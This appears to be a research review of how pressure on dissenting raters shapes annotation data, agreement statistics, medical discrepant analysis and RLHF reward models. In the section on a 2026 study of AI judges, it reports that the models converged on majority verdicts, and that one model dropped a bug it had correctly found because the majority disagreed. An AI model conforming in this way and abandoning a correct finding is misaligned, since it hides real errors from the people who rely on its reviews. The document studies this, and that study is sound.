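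The researchers also tried discarding judgments whose excerpts did not resemble anyone else's. This raised the accuracy of the five-worker majority from 92% to 96%, but a follow-up study found that the same filters reduced accuracy. Even where such a filter works, it would be a poor way to find legitimate minority judgments, because a rater who notices something everyone else missed will probably cite a different passage.

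All these figures measure accuracy against a preset answer about relevance. They are good evidence that requiring reasons can reduce careless mistakes, but they do not show whether people report their tastes more faithfully when they have to explain them. A rater who chooses A, the list about the father's driving, can easily write "It covers every step." A rater who prefers B may find it harder to explain why a list is the wrong way to begin, and could settle for A even if raters who choose A must also give a reason.

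### Which features decide the outcome?

The best-supported factors in how justification affects an answer are when people learn they must justify it and whether they know what answer the audience wants. The 1989 experiment varied both, and the same demand for justification led to more complex thinking, a change of attitude or simpler thinking, depending on the combination. Raters have the best chance of giving better answers when they know beforehand that they will have to give reasons and cannot guess the preferred answer.

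Who has to give reasons should matter too, but the evidence is more indirect. Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for excerpts only when workers judged a page relevant, because one passage can show that a page is relevant but can hardly prove that the whole page is irrelevant. They decided against this because it might push workers towards "not relevant", which would then take less effort. They did not test this design, so the size of that push is unknown. Requiring reasons only from dissenters would create a similar incentive to agree, if raters could guess which answer would count as dissent.

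Who asks for a justification, and how they ask, may also change the response. In a review quoted by Beck, Lerner and Tetlock warn that people who see an audience as illegitimate may assert their views more vigorously or disengage from the task. A rater with relevant experience might react this way to a reviewer who has none. Patil and colleagues point out that a few words can turn a polite request into a demand. They contrast "justify/defend your views" with "help us to understand why you see things as you do", though they add that researchers have not yet fully investigated the effects of such wording.

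Raters may not find every request to justify an answer unpleasant. Tetlock and colleagues found that participants who expected to justify their views felt more nervous and uncomfortable than others, but also enjoyed the experiment more. Those participants' pay and future work did not depend on the conversation. A rater whose pay or future work does may take even the friendlier wording as a warning if it comes only after an unpopular answer.

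## Can a dissenting rater change the group's mind, and does discussion improve labels?

When the third rater explains why a list is the wrong way to begin a talk about driving, only the reviewer reads the explanation, though it might have convinced the two raters who picked A. Psychologists call it minority influence when a few dissenters sway a larger group. Other researchers have let raters who disagreed argue before giving a final answer.

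### How often does a minority win people over?

In 1969, Serge Moscovici, Elisabeth Lage and Martial Naffrechoux reversed Asch's design by making the experimenter's confederates the minority. A teaching summary, *Moscovici et al. (1969)*, reports that 172 people, in groups of six, named the colours of 36 blue slides. In groups with a minority, two of the six were confederates. When those two called every slide green, the other four answered "green" 8.42% of the time. When they called 24 slides green and 12 blue, the other four answered "green" 1.25% of the time. Macmillan's textbook chapter *7.4 Minority Influence* reports that 32% of the participants who faced the consistent pair said "green" at least once.

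Asch's majorities got people to repeat an obvious mistake more than four times as often as the minority confederates did, though the tasks differed. A lone rater also lacks the ally that each of those confederates had. But the confederates were wrong about something everyone could see, so a rater with a good reason should be more persuasive.

A minority may influence people in ways that don't show in public. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) report that the consistent pair had changed both people's spoken and private responses. They then tested whether a minority could change what people saw. Staring at a colour leaves an afterimage of roughly the opposite colour, so someone who had begun to see green should report a different afterimage from someone who still saw blue. The researchers presented a confederate as belonging to either a minority or a majority. Afterimages shifted when the confederate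 represented a minority, and shifted more when the confederate was absent.

A later attempt to repeat this produced a different result. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* (1995) used an unmistakably blue slide and found shifts after both minority and majority influence, but none when nobody disagreed. That fits the simpler explanation that any surprising answer makes people look harder at the slide. *Minority Influence and Social Change* describes results in this field as often hard to replicate or open to more conventional explanations. A 1994 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and colleagues did find that, overall, minorities had more effect on private and indirect measures than on what people said publicly. If that applies to raters, a rater persuaded by a dissenter might leave the disputed label unchanged but judge later items differently.

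### What does a group lose when nobody hears the dissent?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argued that dissent can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In her experiments, people who heard a minority disagree considered more possibilities and found correct solutions that the minority had not proposed, while people who heard a majority disagree tended to concentrate on the majority's answer. In 2001, Nemeth and two colleagues found that sincere dissenters stimulated more and better ideas than people assigned to play devil's advocate. A project that has discouraged its dissenters may therefore be unable to replace them by asking someone to argue the other side.

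Raters who work alone don't get this benefit, whether or not a reviewer questions the one who disagrees. Losing it matters where raters can talk, as they could in the chat room of OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. Whether they have to reach agreement may also matter. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) cites Nemeth's finding that jurors who had to be unanimous had more conflict, changed their minds more often and felt more confident in the verdict, though that confidence is welcome only if the verdict is right.

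A group can also overlook a fact that only one person noticed. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, studied datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with a source. Two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, separately relabelled 222 examples on which AI models had disagreed with the original label, then discussed the examples on which they differed. After the discussion, agreement rose from 75.7% to 93.2%, so disagreements fell from about 54 to about 15, and kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.85.

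Of the labels that changed, 69.3% went from 1 (consistent) to 0 (inconsistent). Nahum and colleagues attribute this to one expert having found an inconsistency that the other had missed. The direction of the changes supports this explanation. Every plain disagreement had one expert on each side, so if they had settled them at random, about half of the changes would have gone each way. An expert who has found an inconsistency can also easily show it to the other, who has nothing comparable to point to.

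Other explanations are possible. The stricter expert may have been more forceful, or the two may have agreed to mark doubtful cases as inconsistent. The study is good evidence that the experts exchanged information, but it does not measure how often they ended up right, because it treated their reconciled labels as the correct answers and had no independent answer key.

Crowd workers who labelled examples from the same datasets did not talk to each other. Among the examples that all three workers called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and final labels. These workers were poor at the task, with a kappa of only 0.07, but the problem would also arise with better raters. If three raters each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a subtle contradiction, at least one will notice it 49% of the time, but two or more will do so only 10% of the time. The group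 therefore catches nearly half of such errors if a lone rater who sees the contradiction can show it to the others, but only a tenth if that rater gives way or is outvoted.

### Is it enough to read the other side's argument?

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a sentence showed that a particular person had lived in a particular place. The rules were not obvious. For instance, a president counted as having lived in the country, but working in a city did not count as having lived there. The researchers chose 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially difficult.

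In an experiment on ten of these sentences, 51 workers gave only an answer, and they were right 59% of the time. Another 116 answered, wrote a justification, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their answer. They were right 66% of the time before reading the argument and 71% afterwards, so more than half of the 12-point gain over the first group came before they read the opposing argument. Having to write a justification may have produced that earlier gain, but Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the two versions of the task had retained different kinds of worker.

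The opposing arguments came from the most accurate workers in an earlier run, and a project can't identify such workers unless many of the answers are already known. In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a right answer after reading a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer after reading a good one. Workers found the researchers' arguments more persuasive, changing their answers 46% of the time after reading one, compared with 20% after reading another worker's argument, but the share of changes that led to the right answer did not clearly differ.

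Drapeau and colleagues got a larger improvement by selecting the readers. Among workers whose own justifications scored as complex on a readability formula, accuracy rose from 63% to 78% when they reconsidered. The filter is crude, and a project that adopted it could easily lose good raters who write briefly or in a second language.

With this filter, the complete system reached 84% accuracy. On the same budget, a majority vote reached 58%, and a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers reached 64%. Buying more votes hardly helped, because the majority was wrong about some sentences regardless of how many workers voted. Kutlu and colleagues, by contrast, reported that extra labels were a better use of money than showing workers a counterargument. The difference may be due to the choice of such hard sentences, since argument helps most when the majority is wrong.

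In this system, the first worker to disagree with earlier answers writes a justification and then reads the opposing one. If that worker switches, the system discards the justification, so later workers never see the withdrawn dissent. The researchers reasoned that someone who switches had little confidence in the argument. But their own prototype had shown that people also switch for reasons other than a better argument, which undermines the rule.

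*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) reported a more discouraging result for arguments that readers could not reply to. Workers were slightly more likely to choose the side with the longer argument. In a survey, 51 said they had used the arguments, while 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading. Another 19 gave answers that fit neither group.

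### Does it help to talk?

In a live conversation, people can question an argument as well as read it. In *Cicero*, workers with opposing answers discussed them in pairs by chat. On questions like MicroTalk's, individual workers' accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when they only read a counterargument. On a word-association task with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

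Workers in Cicero had to pass a training test before they could argue. In pilot runs, the researchers noticed that arguments were more convincing when they referred to the instructions, so they rewrote the instructions as five short, named rules that workers could cite. A worker who was outargued could check whether the partner had described the rule correctly.

Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, found accuracy gains with less preparation. Mechanical Turk workers labelled dogs as huskies or malamutes, copied licence plates from photographs, or transcribed short recordings. Each worker answered alone, saw a partner's answer, chatted for two minutes and could then revise. Final answers were more accurate than first answers in all three tasks. The majority label was wrong for roughly 20% of the dog images when workers labelled them alone and roughly 10% after discussion.

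Some of the improvement could have come from social pressure. Workers who knew they would meet a partner spent 21 seconds on their own answer to a dog picture, while those working independently spent 16. But their first answers were clearly better only in the transcription task, so Ho and Yin attribute most of the improvement to the conversations. The chat logs are consistent with that explanation. One worker had zoomed in on a licence plate to make out the letters. Another pointed out that a speaker pronounced "was" with a v-sound, so a word that sounded like "vinning" was probably "winning".

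Pairs also have no majority, so neither rater can outvote the other when they disagree. In a group of three, the other two raters can outvote a lone dissenter.

### What happens when the vote is two to one?

Schaekermann and colleagues put 316 Mechanical Turk workers into groups of three with exactly one dissenter on each disputed item. Some groups judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, and others whether a sentence showed that someone had lived or died in a place. Every member had to comment in each of two rounds of discussion. Members then chose a final label separately, with "irresolvable" as a third option. Workers who had few disputes received other items to label, so agreeing with everyone saved no work.

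On 25 items with known answers, workers who discussed their disagreements were significantly more accurate afterwards. A smaller set of workers could reconsider after seeing how their group had voted, but without discussion. Another set reconsidered without seeing the votes. Neither set was detectably more accurate than workers giving their first answers.

This is some of the most useful evidence on the reviewer's message, because telling a rater that an answer was unusual is close to showing the votes without a discussion. It isn't conclusive, because the two comparison groups had only 26 and 24 workers, and the accuracy scores left out answers changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the hardest items. In *Collab*, by contrast, seeing a summary of others' labels seemed to improve accuracy.

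Groups that began with a two-to-one split settled on the majority's answer about half the time. Dissenters prevailed in only some of the rest, because those include groups that stayed divided. The researchers conclude that their design discourages groupthink, meaning agreement for the sake of agreement. The result is consistent with that, but they did not test discussions without the extra work for people who agreed or without the "irresolvable" option, so it's unclear how much these features helped.

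Disputes were less likely to end in agreement when members blamed a vague definition, contradictory evidence or the subjective nature of the item, perhaps because there was nothing to settle. When members thought an item needed more expertise, groups that reached agreement were less likely to agree on the correct answer. A rater who knows something the others don't may therefore have trouble conveying it, even in a well-designed discussion.

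### How much can the vote count do by itself?

When people talk freely, the effect of their votes is hard to separate from the effect of their reasons. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) separated the two using AI models. Seven models from different companies judged whether 600 pieces of computer code were correct, and Shu tested the code to check their verdicts. Each model first judged alone. In each of three later rounds, it saw the other six models' verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and judged again.

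Shu followed 291 pieces of code on which every model gave a readable verdict in all rounds. The share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two pieces of code. In the first round, 96.3% of changes were towards the majority the model had seen.

Shu then varied what the models saw before their second judgment, using 280 items common to all conditions.

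| What the models saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First judgment, made alone | 43.2% |
| Only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The other models' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Showing the models real verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of the full rise in unanimity, but just asking them to look again, with no votes on display, produced 79.6%. Adding the verdicts raised unanimity by another 6 points, and adding the reasons raised it by a further 4.3. The votes had a clearer effect on which way the models moved. When the verdicts were random, 89.5% of changes still went towards the majority the model saw.

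In one case, a model correctly found a bug but then withdrew its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". It did not address the bug it had found.

Discussion made the majority's errors harder to find. Before the models saw one another's verdicts, the majority was wrong on 24 items, and at least one model had dissented on 16 of them. Checking only split votes would have found two-thirds of the errors. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 items, and all of those verdicts were unanimous, so the same check would have found none.

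These results apply fairly directly to panels of AI judges, although Shu had to drop about half of the items, mostly because one model gave unreadable answers, and the dropped items were the more disputed ones. The results are much weaker evidence about people. The models had no reviewer to please and no pay to lose, so the experiment can't show how those pressures work, and a person asked to look again may behave quite differently from a model. Schaekermann and colleagues found that human discussion improved accuracy, while Shu found almost no improvement when models exchanged short written reasons. Shu's experiment still gives a reason for caution with human raters, because it shows that a group can become almost unanimous without becoming noticeably more accurate. Higher agreement after a meeting is therefore poor evidence that the meeting went well.

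### When do reasons get through?

Discussion worked best when one person could point to something the other could check, such as a letter on a licence plate, a rule in the instructions or a sentence that contradicted its source. The listener could then judge the point without having to trust the speaker or consider how many people agreed. Arguments that were merely well written also changed people's minds, but less reliably in the right direction.

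Raters have less to check in the question about the father's driving. The third rater can describe how a parent reacted to being handed a list, and one of the others may realise they hadn't pictured that conversation and genuinely change their mind. If the others listen and still prefer A, the project has two honest votes for A and one for B, and that is an acceptable result. The discussion fails if the third rater switches to A only because the other two chose it.

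Who receives the reasons also matters. In the successful experiments, people on both sides of a dispute could make their case and reconsider. Here, the reviewer tells the third rater that the answer was unusual but not why the others chose A, and the other raters never see the third rater's explanation. The third rater could therefore switch to A, but the others have no opportunity to switch to B.

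## What happens when only disagreement is checked or penalised?

After one message about an unusual answer, the third rater knows that disagreeing takes extra time and can consider this before choosing on the next comparison. The simple model below uses invented numbers to illustrate when that extra time would be enough to make someone give an answer they don't believe.

### When is it worth giving in?

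Suppose a rater prefers one of two answers and believes, with probability q, that the consensus will favour the same one. A reviewer questions every rating that differs from the consensus. Each question places a burden K on the rater, which covers the time it takes to reply and any worry about losing future work. Rating honestly is worth v to the rater.

An honest answer draws a question if the consensus goes the other way, which has probability 1 − q, so on average it is worth v − (1 − q)K. The other answer draws a question with probability q, so it is worth −qK. Giving in is therefore the better choice when:

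(1 − 2q)K > v

Suppose the rater earns $18 an hour and a reply takes five minutes of unpaid time, so K is $1.50. The rater would give up 60 cents to answer honestly, so v is $0.60. On the driving question, the rater prefers the gentler answer but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the others will too. Choosing the gentler answer is worth 0.60 − 0.8 × 1.50, or −$0.60. Choosing the list is worth −0.2 × 1.50, or −$0.30, which is 30 cents better.

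With these values, the rater gives in whenever q is below 30%. If K rises to $6, perhaps because questions can lead to removal from the project, the cutoff rises to 45%. It never reaches 50%, because someone who expects to be in the majority has nothing to gain by switching. If K is below 60 cents, the rater always answers honestly, even when certain of being alone, so a quick, friendly question to people who care about their answers may do no harm.

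### Who feels the pressure?

The formula depends on whether raters expect to disagree, which has little to do with whether they are wrong. A nurse who knows a common piece of medical advice is out of date may expect most raters to miss it. If she puts q at 10%, the left-hand side is $1.20, twice what honesty is worth to the rater in the example. A rater who skimmed the same answers and overlooked the problem probably assumes everyone else will agree. With q at 90%, the left-hand side is negative, so the prospect of being questioned gives this rater no reason to change anything, though the reviewer may catch the careless answer later.

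The model leaves out effort, which the penalty could usefully encourage. If a second reading would raise a rater's chance of matching the consensus from 80% to 90%, it would save the rater an average of 15 cents in penalties, or 30 seconds' pay. A rater who can reread the answers in less time than that has a financial reason to do so.

The pressure to switch disappears if the reviewer opens a fixed share of all answers, regardless of agreement, and judges them on their merits. Both choices then carry the same risk of a question, and honesty is still worth 60 cents. More generally, if the reviewer questions a share d of dissenting answers and a share a of agreeing ones, giving in is better when:

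(1 − 2q)(d − a)K > v

The incentive to switch from dissent to agreement depends only on the gap between the share of dissenting answers questioned and the share of agreeing answers questioned. In the driving example, a reviewer who questions every dissenting answer could remove that incentive by also questioning a third of the agreeing ones. But a reviewer who picks answers at random and then marks down the unusual ones restores the pressure, because only dissenters risk a penalty when picked.

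Raters can also leave. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied 1,134 Mechanical Turk workers who checked whether short descriptions matched parts of images. The researchers hid three gold items in each batch of 58 questions and scored workers on their last 30. Workers who fell below a threshold, set at 96% for some and 70% for others, risked having their work rejected. Only some workers could see their scores.

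Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference. But the strict threshold allowed only one mistake in 30, and of the 267 workers who faced it and could see their scores, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. Someone who gets 95% of such questions right will make at least two mistakes in 30 about 45% of the time, so the threshold probably drove away some fairly good workers.

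This is a weak test of the switching model, because the gold items had obvious answers and workers had no reason to expect an honest answer to be unpopular. In one item, workers had to say whether a picture of a woman in a white dress showed "a very tall sailboat". The result does suggest that people who keep failing a check may quit instead of adapting. If dissenters do the same, a project loses all their later judgments, including those everyone would have agreed on.

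### A thousand questions with right answers

The switching model doesn't show whether giving in damages the data. Suppose three raters independently judge 1,000 items, each with two possible answers, only one of which is right. Each rater is right 80% of the time.

| Raters who are right | Items | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 512 | Right |
| Two | 384 | Right |
| One | 96 | Wrong |
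| None | 8 | Wrong |

The majority is right on 896 items. The raters split on 480 items, and the dissenter is wrong on 384 (80%) of those, so most dissent here is error.

Now suppose a reviewer messages each dissenter and 90% of them give in, whether they were right or wrong. The number of unanimous items rises from 520 to 952 out of 1,000. None of the majority labels change, so accuracy is still 89.6%.

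The accuracy of individual answers rises from 80% to about 89%, because most of the people who switched had been wrong. A project that trains on every vote would benefit from that improvement, but it could get slightly higher accuracy by taking a majority vote and not checking or penalising dissenters.

The messages make the majority's mistakes harder to find later. Before them, 96 of the majority's 104 errors were on split items, where a second look would find them. Afterwards, only about 10 were on split items, and the other 94 were on items with unanimous labels. The error rate among unanimous items rose from 1.5% to almost 10%, so agreement became a much poorer guide to which labels are safe to trust.

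If a reviewer who is always right settles the 480 splits instead, accuracy rises to 99.2%, and the only remaining errors are the eight items that all three raters got wrong. This uses the reviewer's time efficiently, because it takes five reviews of split items to find one error by the majority, compared with 65 reviews of unanimous items.

Real reviewers make mistakes too. A reviewer who is right on 90% of the split votes would raise accuracy to 94.4%. One who ignores the votes and is right on only 80% of the splits would leave it at 89.6%, the same as the majority vote, so a project would gain no accuracy by paying someone no better than its raters to settle disputes.

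Messages to dissenters could help if mistaken dissenters switched to the majority's answer and correct ones kept their own. If 90% of the mistaken ones switched and none of the others did, only 134 splits would remain, and the majority would be wrong on 96 of them. The reviewer could then reach 99.2% with little more than a quarter of the work. This is probably the best argument for questioning dissenters, but it depends on their responding this way, and workers in MicroTalk's early prototype often did not. It also requires a reviewer to settle the remaining disputes, because a majority vote would still overrule the 96 correct dissenters.

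The example also assumes that raters err independently. When they share a blind spot, many errors are unanimous from the start, and checking disagreements will not find them. Nahum and colleagues' crowd workers, for example, often agreed that a text was consistent when it was not.

### What medical researchers learned from rechecking conflicts

Medical researchers argued over a similar practice, called discrepant analysis, in the 1990s. To evaluate a new test for an infection such as chlamydia, researchers often compared it with an imperfect established test. They used a third test to decide which was right when the two disagreed, but assumed that both were right when they agreed.

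Hadgu (1996) objected in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* that the method makes new tests look better than they are, even when the third test is perfect. An example in the US FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* shows how this happens.

Researchers give both tests to 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The tests agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. The researchers then give the other nine a perfect third test, which shows that the new test was right about eight of them. After correcting the table, they can report that the new test agrees with the corrected results for 219 of 220 people, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, and nobody rechecked those results.

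The error is largest for sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom a test detects. The new test's true sensitivity is 86.3%. Comparing it with the older test gives 90.9%, and rechecking the conflicts moves the estimate further from the truth, to 97.8% in the updated table. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise apparent agreement but never lower it. The FDA points out that even settling the conflicts by coin toss would raise agreement. In this example, a coin toss would raise it to about 98% on average.

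The older test diagnosed 205 of the 220 people correctly. Rechecking the conflicts raised that to 213, but it also made the estimate of how good the new test was less accurate. Similarly, an annotation project that reviews only dissenting answers can expect to fix some labels if its reviewer is good, but also to overestimate any rater who shares the majority's mistakes.

The method had defenders. In *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, Green, Black and Johnson (1998) compared the bias from discrepant analysis with the bias from trusting the older test, cell culture, alone under conditions typical of chlamydia testing. For specificity, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, discrepant analysis had a small bias, generally smaller than that of culture. The results for sensitivity were less reassuring, because the accuracy of the estimate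 depended heavily on whether culture ever gave a false positive.

Hadgu's *Discrepant analysis* (1999) rejected the conclusion about specificity and argued that the overestimates could be large enough to matter to patients. It also argued on principle that a new test should have no part in determining who has the disease, whereas in discrepant analysis the new test helps decide whose results are rechecked.

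The statistical disagreement is partly about which cases are typical. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias usually makes the new test look more accurate than it is, and that its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how many specimens are abnormal. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, showed that rechecking conflicts always raises the estimates but does not always make them less accurate. In their invented example, the new test's true sensitivity is 95.6%. Comparing it with the older test gives an estimate of 90%, and rechecking every conflict raises that to 98.6%, which is too high but closer to the truth.

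Their remedy was to recheck a random sample of the agreeing cases as well. In the same example, 800 rechecks spread across agreeing and disagreeing results gave an estimate about as precise as one from 1,450 specimens tested without that design. The FDA also wants researchers to check at least some agreeing cases with the best available test.

Researchers still differ in how they use the results of rechecking only disagreements. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* describes using a third test to recheck 86 conflicting results. The third test agreed with the new one in 55 of them, but the researchers did not reclassify any result because they had retested only the conflicts. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports a figure for a meningitis test that improved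 to 95.3% after the researchers rechecked the discrepancies.

### Does paying raters for agreement make them more accurate?

A project can also reward agreement directly. This may produce good results if most raters would have been right anyway, because the easiest way to match the other raters is then to work out the right answer.

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, tested social and financial incentives on online workers doing content analysis. Workers were more accurate when they had financial incentives and were also asked to think about how their peers would respond. Most of the other incentives had little effect. Workers in India did significantly worse than those in the United States, whichever incentive they had.

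This suggests that thinking about other raters' answers doesn't always make a judgment worse. It may make people take the question more seriously, or drop an unusual reading of the instructions. But researchers could measure accuracy on the task these workers were doing, and the workers did better than chance overall. The same incentive would probably work badly on questions of taste, or when a rater knows something that the others don't.

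### An impossibility theorem

The switching model treats q, a rater's belief about what others will do, as fixed, but the other raters are making the same calculation. Suppose 60% of a rater pool prefers the gentler answer to the driving question, but everyone has heard that reviewers like lists and puts the chance of a consensus for the gentler answer at 20%. With the values used above, all of them pick the list. The project then records a unanimous preference for the list, which most of its raters do not hold, and the raters see their belief about each other confirmed.

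In *Crowd & Prejudice*, Della Penna and Reid (2012) proved a general result about such traps. They studied algorithms that try to identify good workers without gold items, by looking at who agrees with whom. One of their examples is a word that sounds like a word in another language but may mean something else. The Spanish word *embarazada*, for instance, means "pregnant", but someone who knows no Spanish would guess "embarrassed". A bilingual worker who expects most others to guess that way and wants to keep the job has a reason to write "embarrassed" too.

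The theorem assumes that each item has a true label that the algorithm cannot see. Informed workers receive a signal related to the true label. All workers, informed or not, also receive a "prejudice", a signal that carries no information about the truth. The theorem also assumes that workers answer at the same time without seeing one another's answers, and that they care only about whether the algorithm classes them as informed. In the switching model, this means v is zero, so they give in whenever q is below 50%.

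Della Penna and Reid consider any algorithm that works when most workers are informed and truthful and the rest answer at random. They find three equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that no worker can improve on by changing alone:

- **Everyone answers at random.** This is fragile, because two workers who start following the prejudice are enough to draw in the rest.
- **Informed workers tell the truth and the others answer at random.** The algorithm then works as intended.
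- **Everyone reports the prejudice.** An informed worker who told the truth would look like the odd one out.

The proof compares two situations. In one, every worker is informed and truthful. In the other, every worker reports a prejudice that happens to produce the same answers. The algorithm receives only the answers, so it must treat both situations alike. It therefore either approves the prejudiced workers or rejects the honest experts.

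Della Penna and Reid anticipate the complaint that this is obvious, since any method that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy will fail when something other than accuracy causes the agreement. They reply that the method itself can cause agreement by giving workers a reason to agree.

The formal model does not quite match the examples. It draws a prejudice at random for each worker separately, so two workers who follow their prejudices could still give different answers. In the translation example, everyone sees the same misleading resemblance. The argument is most convincing for shared cues like this. In preference rating, they might include length, formatting or a reviewer's known tastes.

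The theorem also shows only that the bad equilibrium exists, not how often workers end up in it. Della Penna and Reid guess that workers will settle on whichever signal is more predictable, and call for experiments. Many raters care about giving honest answers, which makes the bad equilibrium easier to avoid than in the theorem.

A few gold items, whose answers are already known, are enough to remove the bad equilibrium. Workers who report the prejudice will get some of these items wrong, which identifies them. The algorithm can then classify other workers by whether they agree with those already identified, and continue through the whole pool if enough workers have labelled the same items. Some payment schemes try to do without gold items by asking workers to predict other people's answers as well as give their own.

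This remedy works much better for questions of fact than for questions of taste. Writing a gold answer to the driving question would require someone to decide what raters ought to prefer. A project could use pairs in which one answer is plainly terrible, but raters may recognise these pairs, answer them honestly and follow the cue on everything else.

### Why a high kappa after filtering cannot certify quality

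The three-rater example shows that a kappa calculated after filtering, such as the 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, provides little information by itself. The table assumes that the two possible answers are equally common and reports kappa between pairs of raters.

| Where the labels come from | Kappa | Majority labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent raters, all items | 0.36 | 89.6% |
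| The same raters, split items dropped | 1 | 98.5% |
| 90% of dissenters give in, all items | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 90% of dissenters give in, remaining splits dropped | 1 | 90.1% |
| Five raters toss coins, three matching answers kept | 1 | 50% |

The second row shows the benefit of filtering when raters work independently. Dropping the items they disagree on leaves a smaller but much more accurate dataset. The fourth row has the same perfect kappa but more than six times as many errors, because pressure on dissenters had made many of the majority's mistakes unanimous before filtering.

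In the last row, the raters choose between two options at random, without reading the question. Any five such answers include at least three that match, so a project that keeps the three closest will find perfect agreement on every item. Preference scales usually have more than two options, which weakens the effect without removing it.

*HelpSteer2* reports that agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 at the start of collection to 0.706 after the researchers and their vendor clarified the guidelines for difficult cases and filtered out outlying ratings and low-agreement raters. The clearer guidelines may well have improved the ratings themselves, but the filtering would have raised kappa even if they had not, and the paper does not separate the two effects.

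The last step is easier to interpret. The researchers dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. Kappa rose from 0.706 to 0.791 for helpfulness and from 0.715 to 0.793 for correctness, which is almost perfectly correlated with helpfulness in this dataset. It rose by only about 0.01 each for complexity and verbosity, although the same raters had scored the same answers. If the step had mainly removed careless work, agreement on those two qualities should also have improved noticeably. Most of the gain probably came from selecting samples for agreement on helpfulness and then measuring agreement on helpfulness.

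## Does the loss of minority judgments reach the reward model?

If one rater switches to the list when it already has a majority, the result of the vote does not change. The effect on the reward model is larger if many raters who prefer the gentler answer have learned to expect questions and so pick the list from the start.

### A question on which 70% prefer the list

Suppose 70% of a large rater pool prefers the list (A) for questions like the one about the father's driving, and 30% prefers the gentler answer (B). If everyone answers honestly and the project trains on every vote, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

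Now suppose 60% of the raters who prefer B choose A to avoid being questioned about choosing B. B's share of the votes falls from 30% to 12%, A's rises to 88%, and A's best-fitting lead becomes ln(0.88/0.12), or 1.99.

Majority voting also widens the lead, even when everyone is honest. Three raters drawn at random from this pool will have a majority for A with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%, which is a lead of 1.29. If the raters have also given in, the same calculation with 0.88 in place of 0.7 gives 96.0% and a lead of 3.18.

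The 60% figure is invented. If only 28% of those who prefer B gave in, pressure would widen the lead by as much as majority voting does. The calculation also assumes that similar questions recur throughout the data, because a project rarely has enough votes on one question to estimate these shares.

### What does a wider lead do to the chatbot?

A leads in all four cases, so a chatbot that always gave the higher-scoring answer would produce the list every time. The size of the lead matters when engineers penalise the chatbot for drifting from its starting point. The table shows how often the chatbot would then choose B if it started equally likely to give either answer. It uses the earlier formula for the odds of A over B, e^(β × lead), where a higher β means the chatbot favours high scores more strongly.

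| Labels used for training | Share for A | Lead | B when β = 1 | B when β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every honest vote | 70% | 0.85 | 30% | 1 in 70 |
| Majority of three honest votes | 78.4% | 1.29 | 22% | 1 in 630 |
| Every vote, 60% of dissenters give in | 88% | 1.99 | 12% | 1 in 21,000 |
| Majority of three, 60% of dissenters give in | 96% | 3.18 | 4% | 1 in 8 million |

At β = 1, pressure on dissenters removes more than half of the gentler answers that users would otherwise receive. Stronger optimisation can remove most of these answers without that pressure. At β = 5, so few remain even when raters vote honestly that most users would not notice losing the rest.

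A wider lead can also change which answer scores higher when style favors one answer and another quality favors the other. Suppose the reward model has learned a lead of 0.85 for lists, and in a new conversation the gentler answer is also more accurate, which adds 1.5 to its score. The gentler answer wins by 0.65. If the model had learned a lead of 1.99 instead, the less accurate list would win by 0.49. This assumes that the model adds the two effects together, which real reward models may do only roughly.

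Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a chatbot virtually disregards the minority's preference. In their simplest example, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. An accurate reward model scores the majority's answer slightly higher, and a chatbot trained only to maximise the score will give that answer every time.

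The usual penalty for drifting does not reliably prevent this, because it preserves any bias the chatbot started with. The researchers show that, in extreme cases, this bias can grow into preference collapse even when the reward model is accurate. If the chatbot already wrote lists 90% of the time, an accurate reward lead of 0.85 for lists, with β at 1, would raise that share to about 95%, although only 70% of raters want lists.

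Xiao and colleagues replaced this penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, and proved that the ideal solution then reproduces the preferences in the reward model. They tested a practical version on two language models, measuring the divergence between each model's preferences and the reward model's, which is zero when the two match. The divergence fell from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

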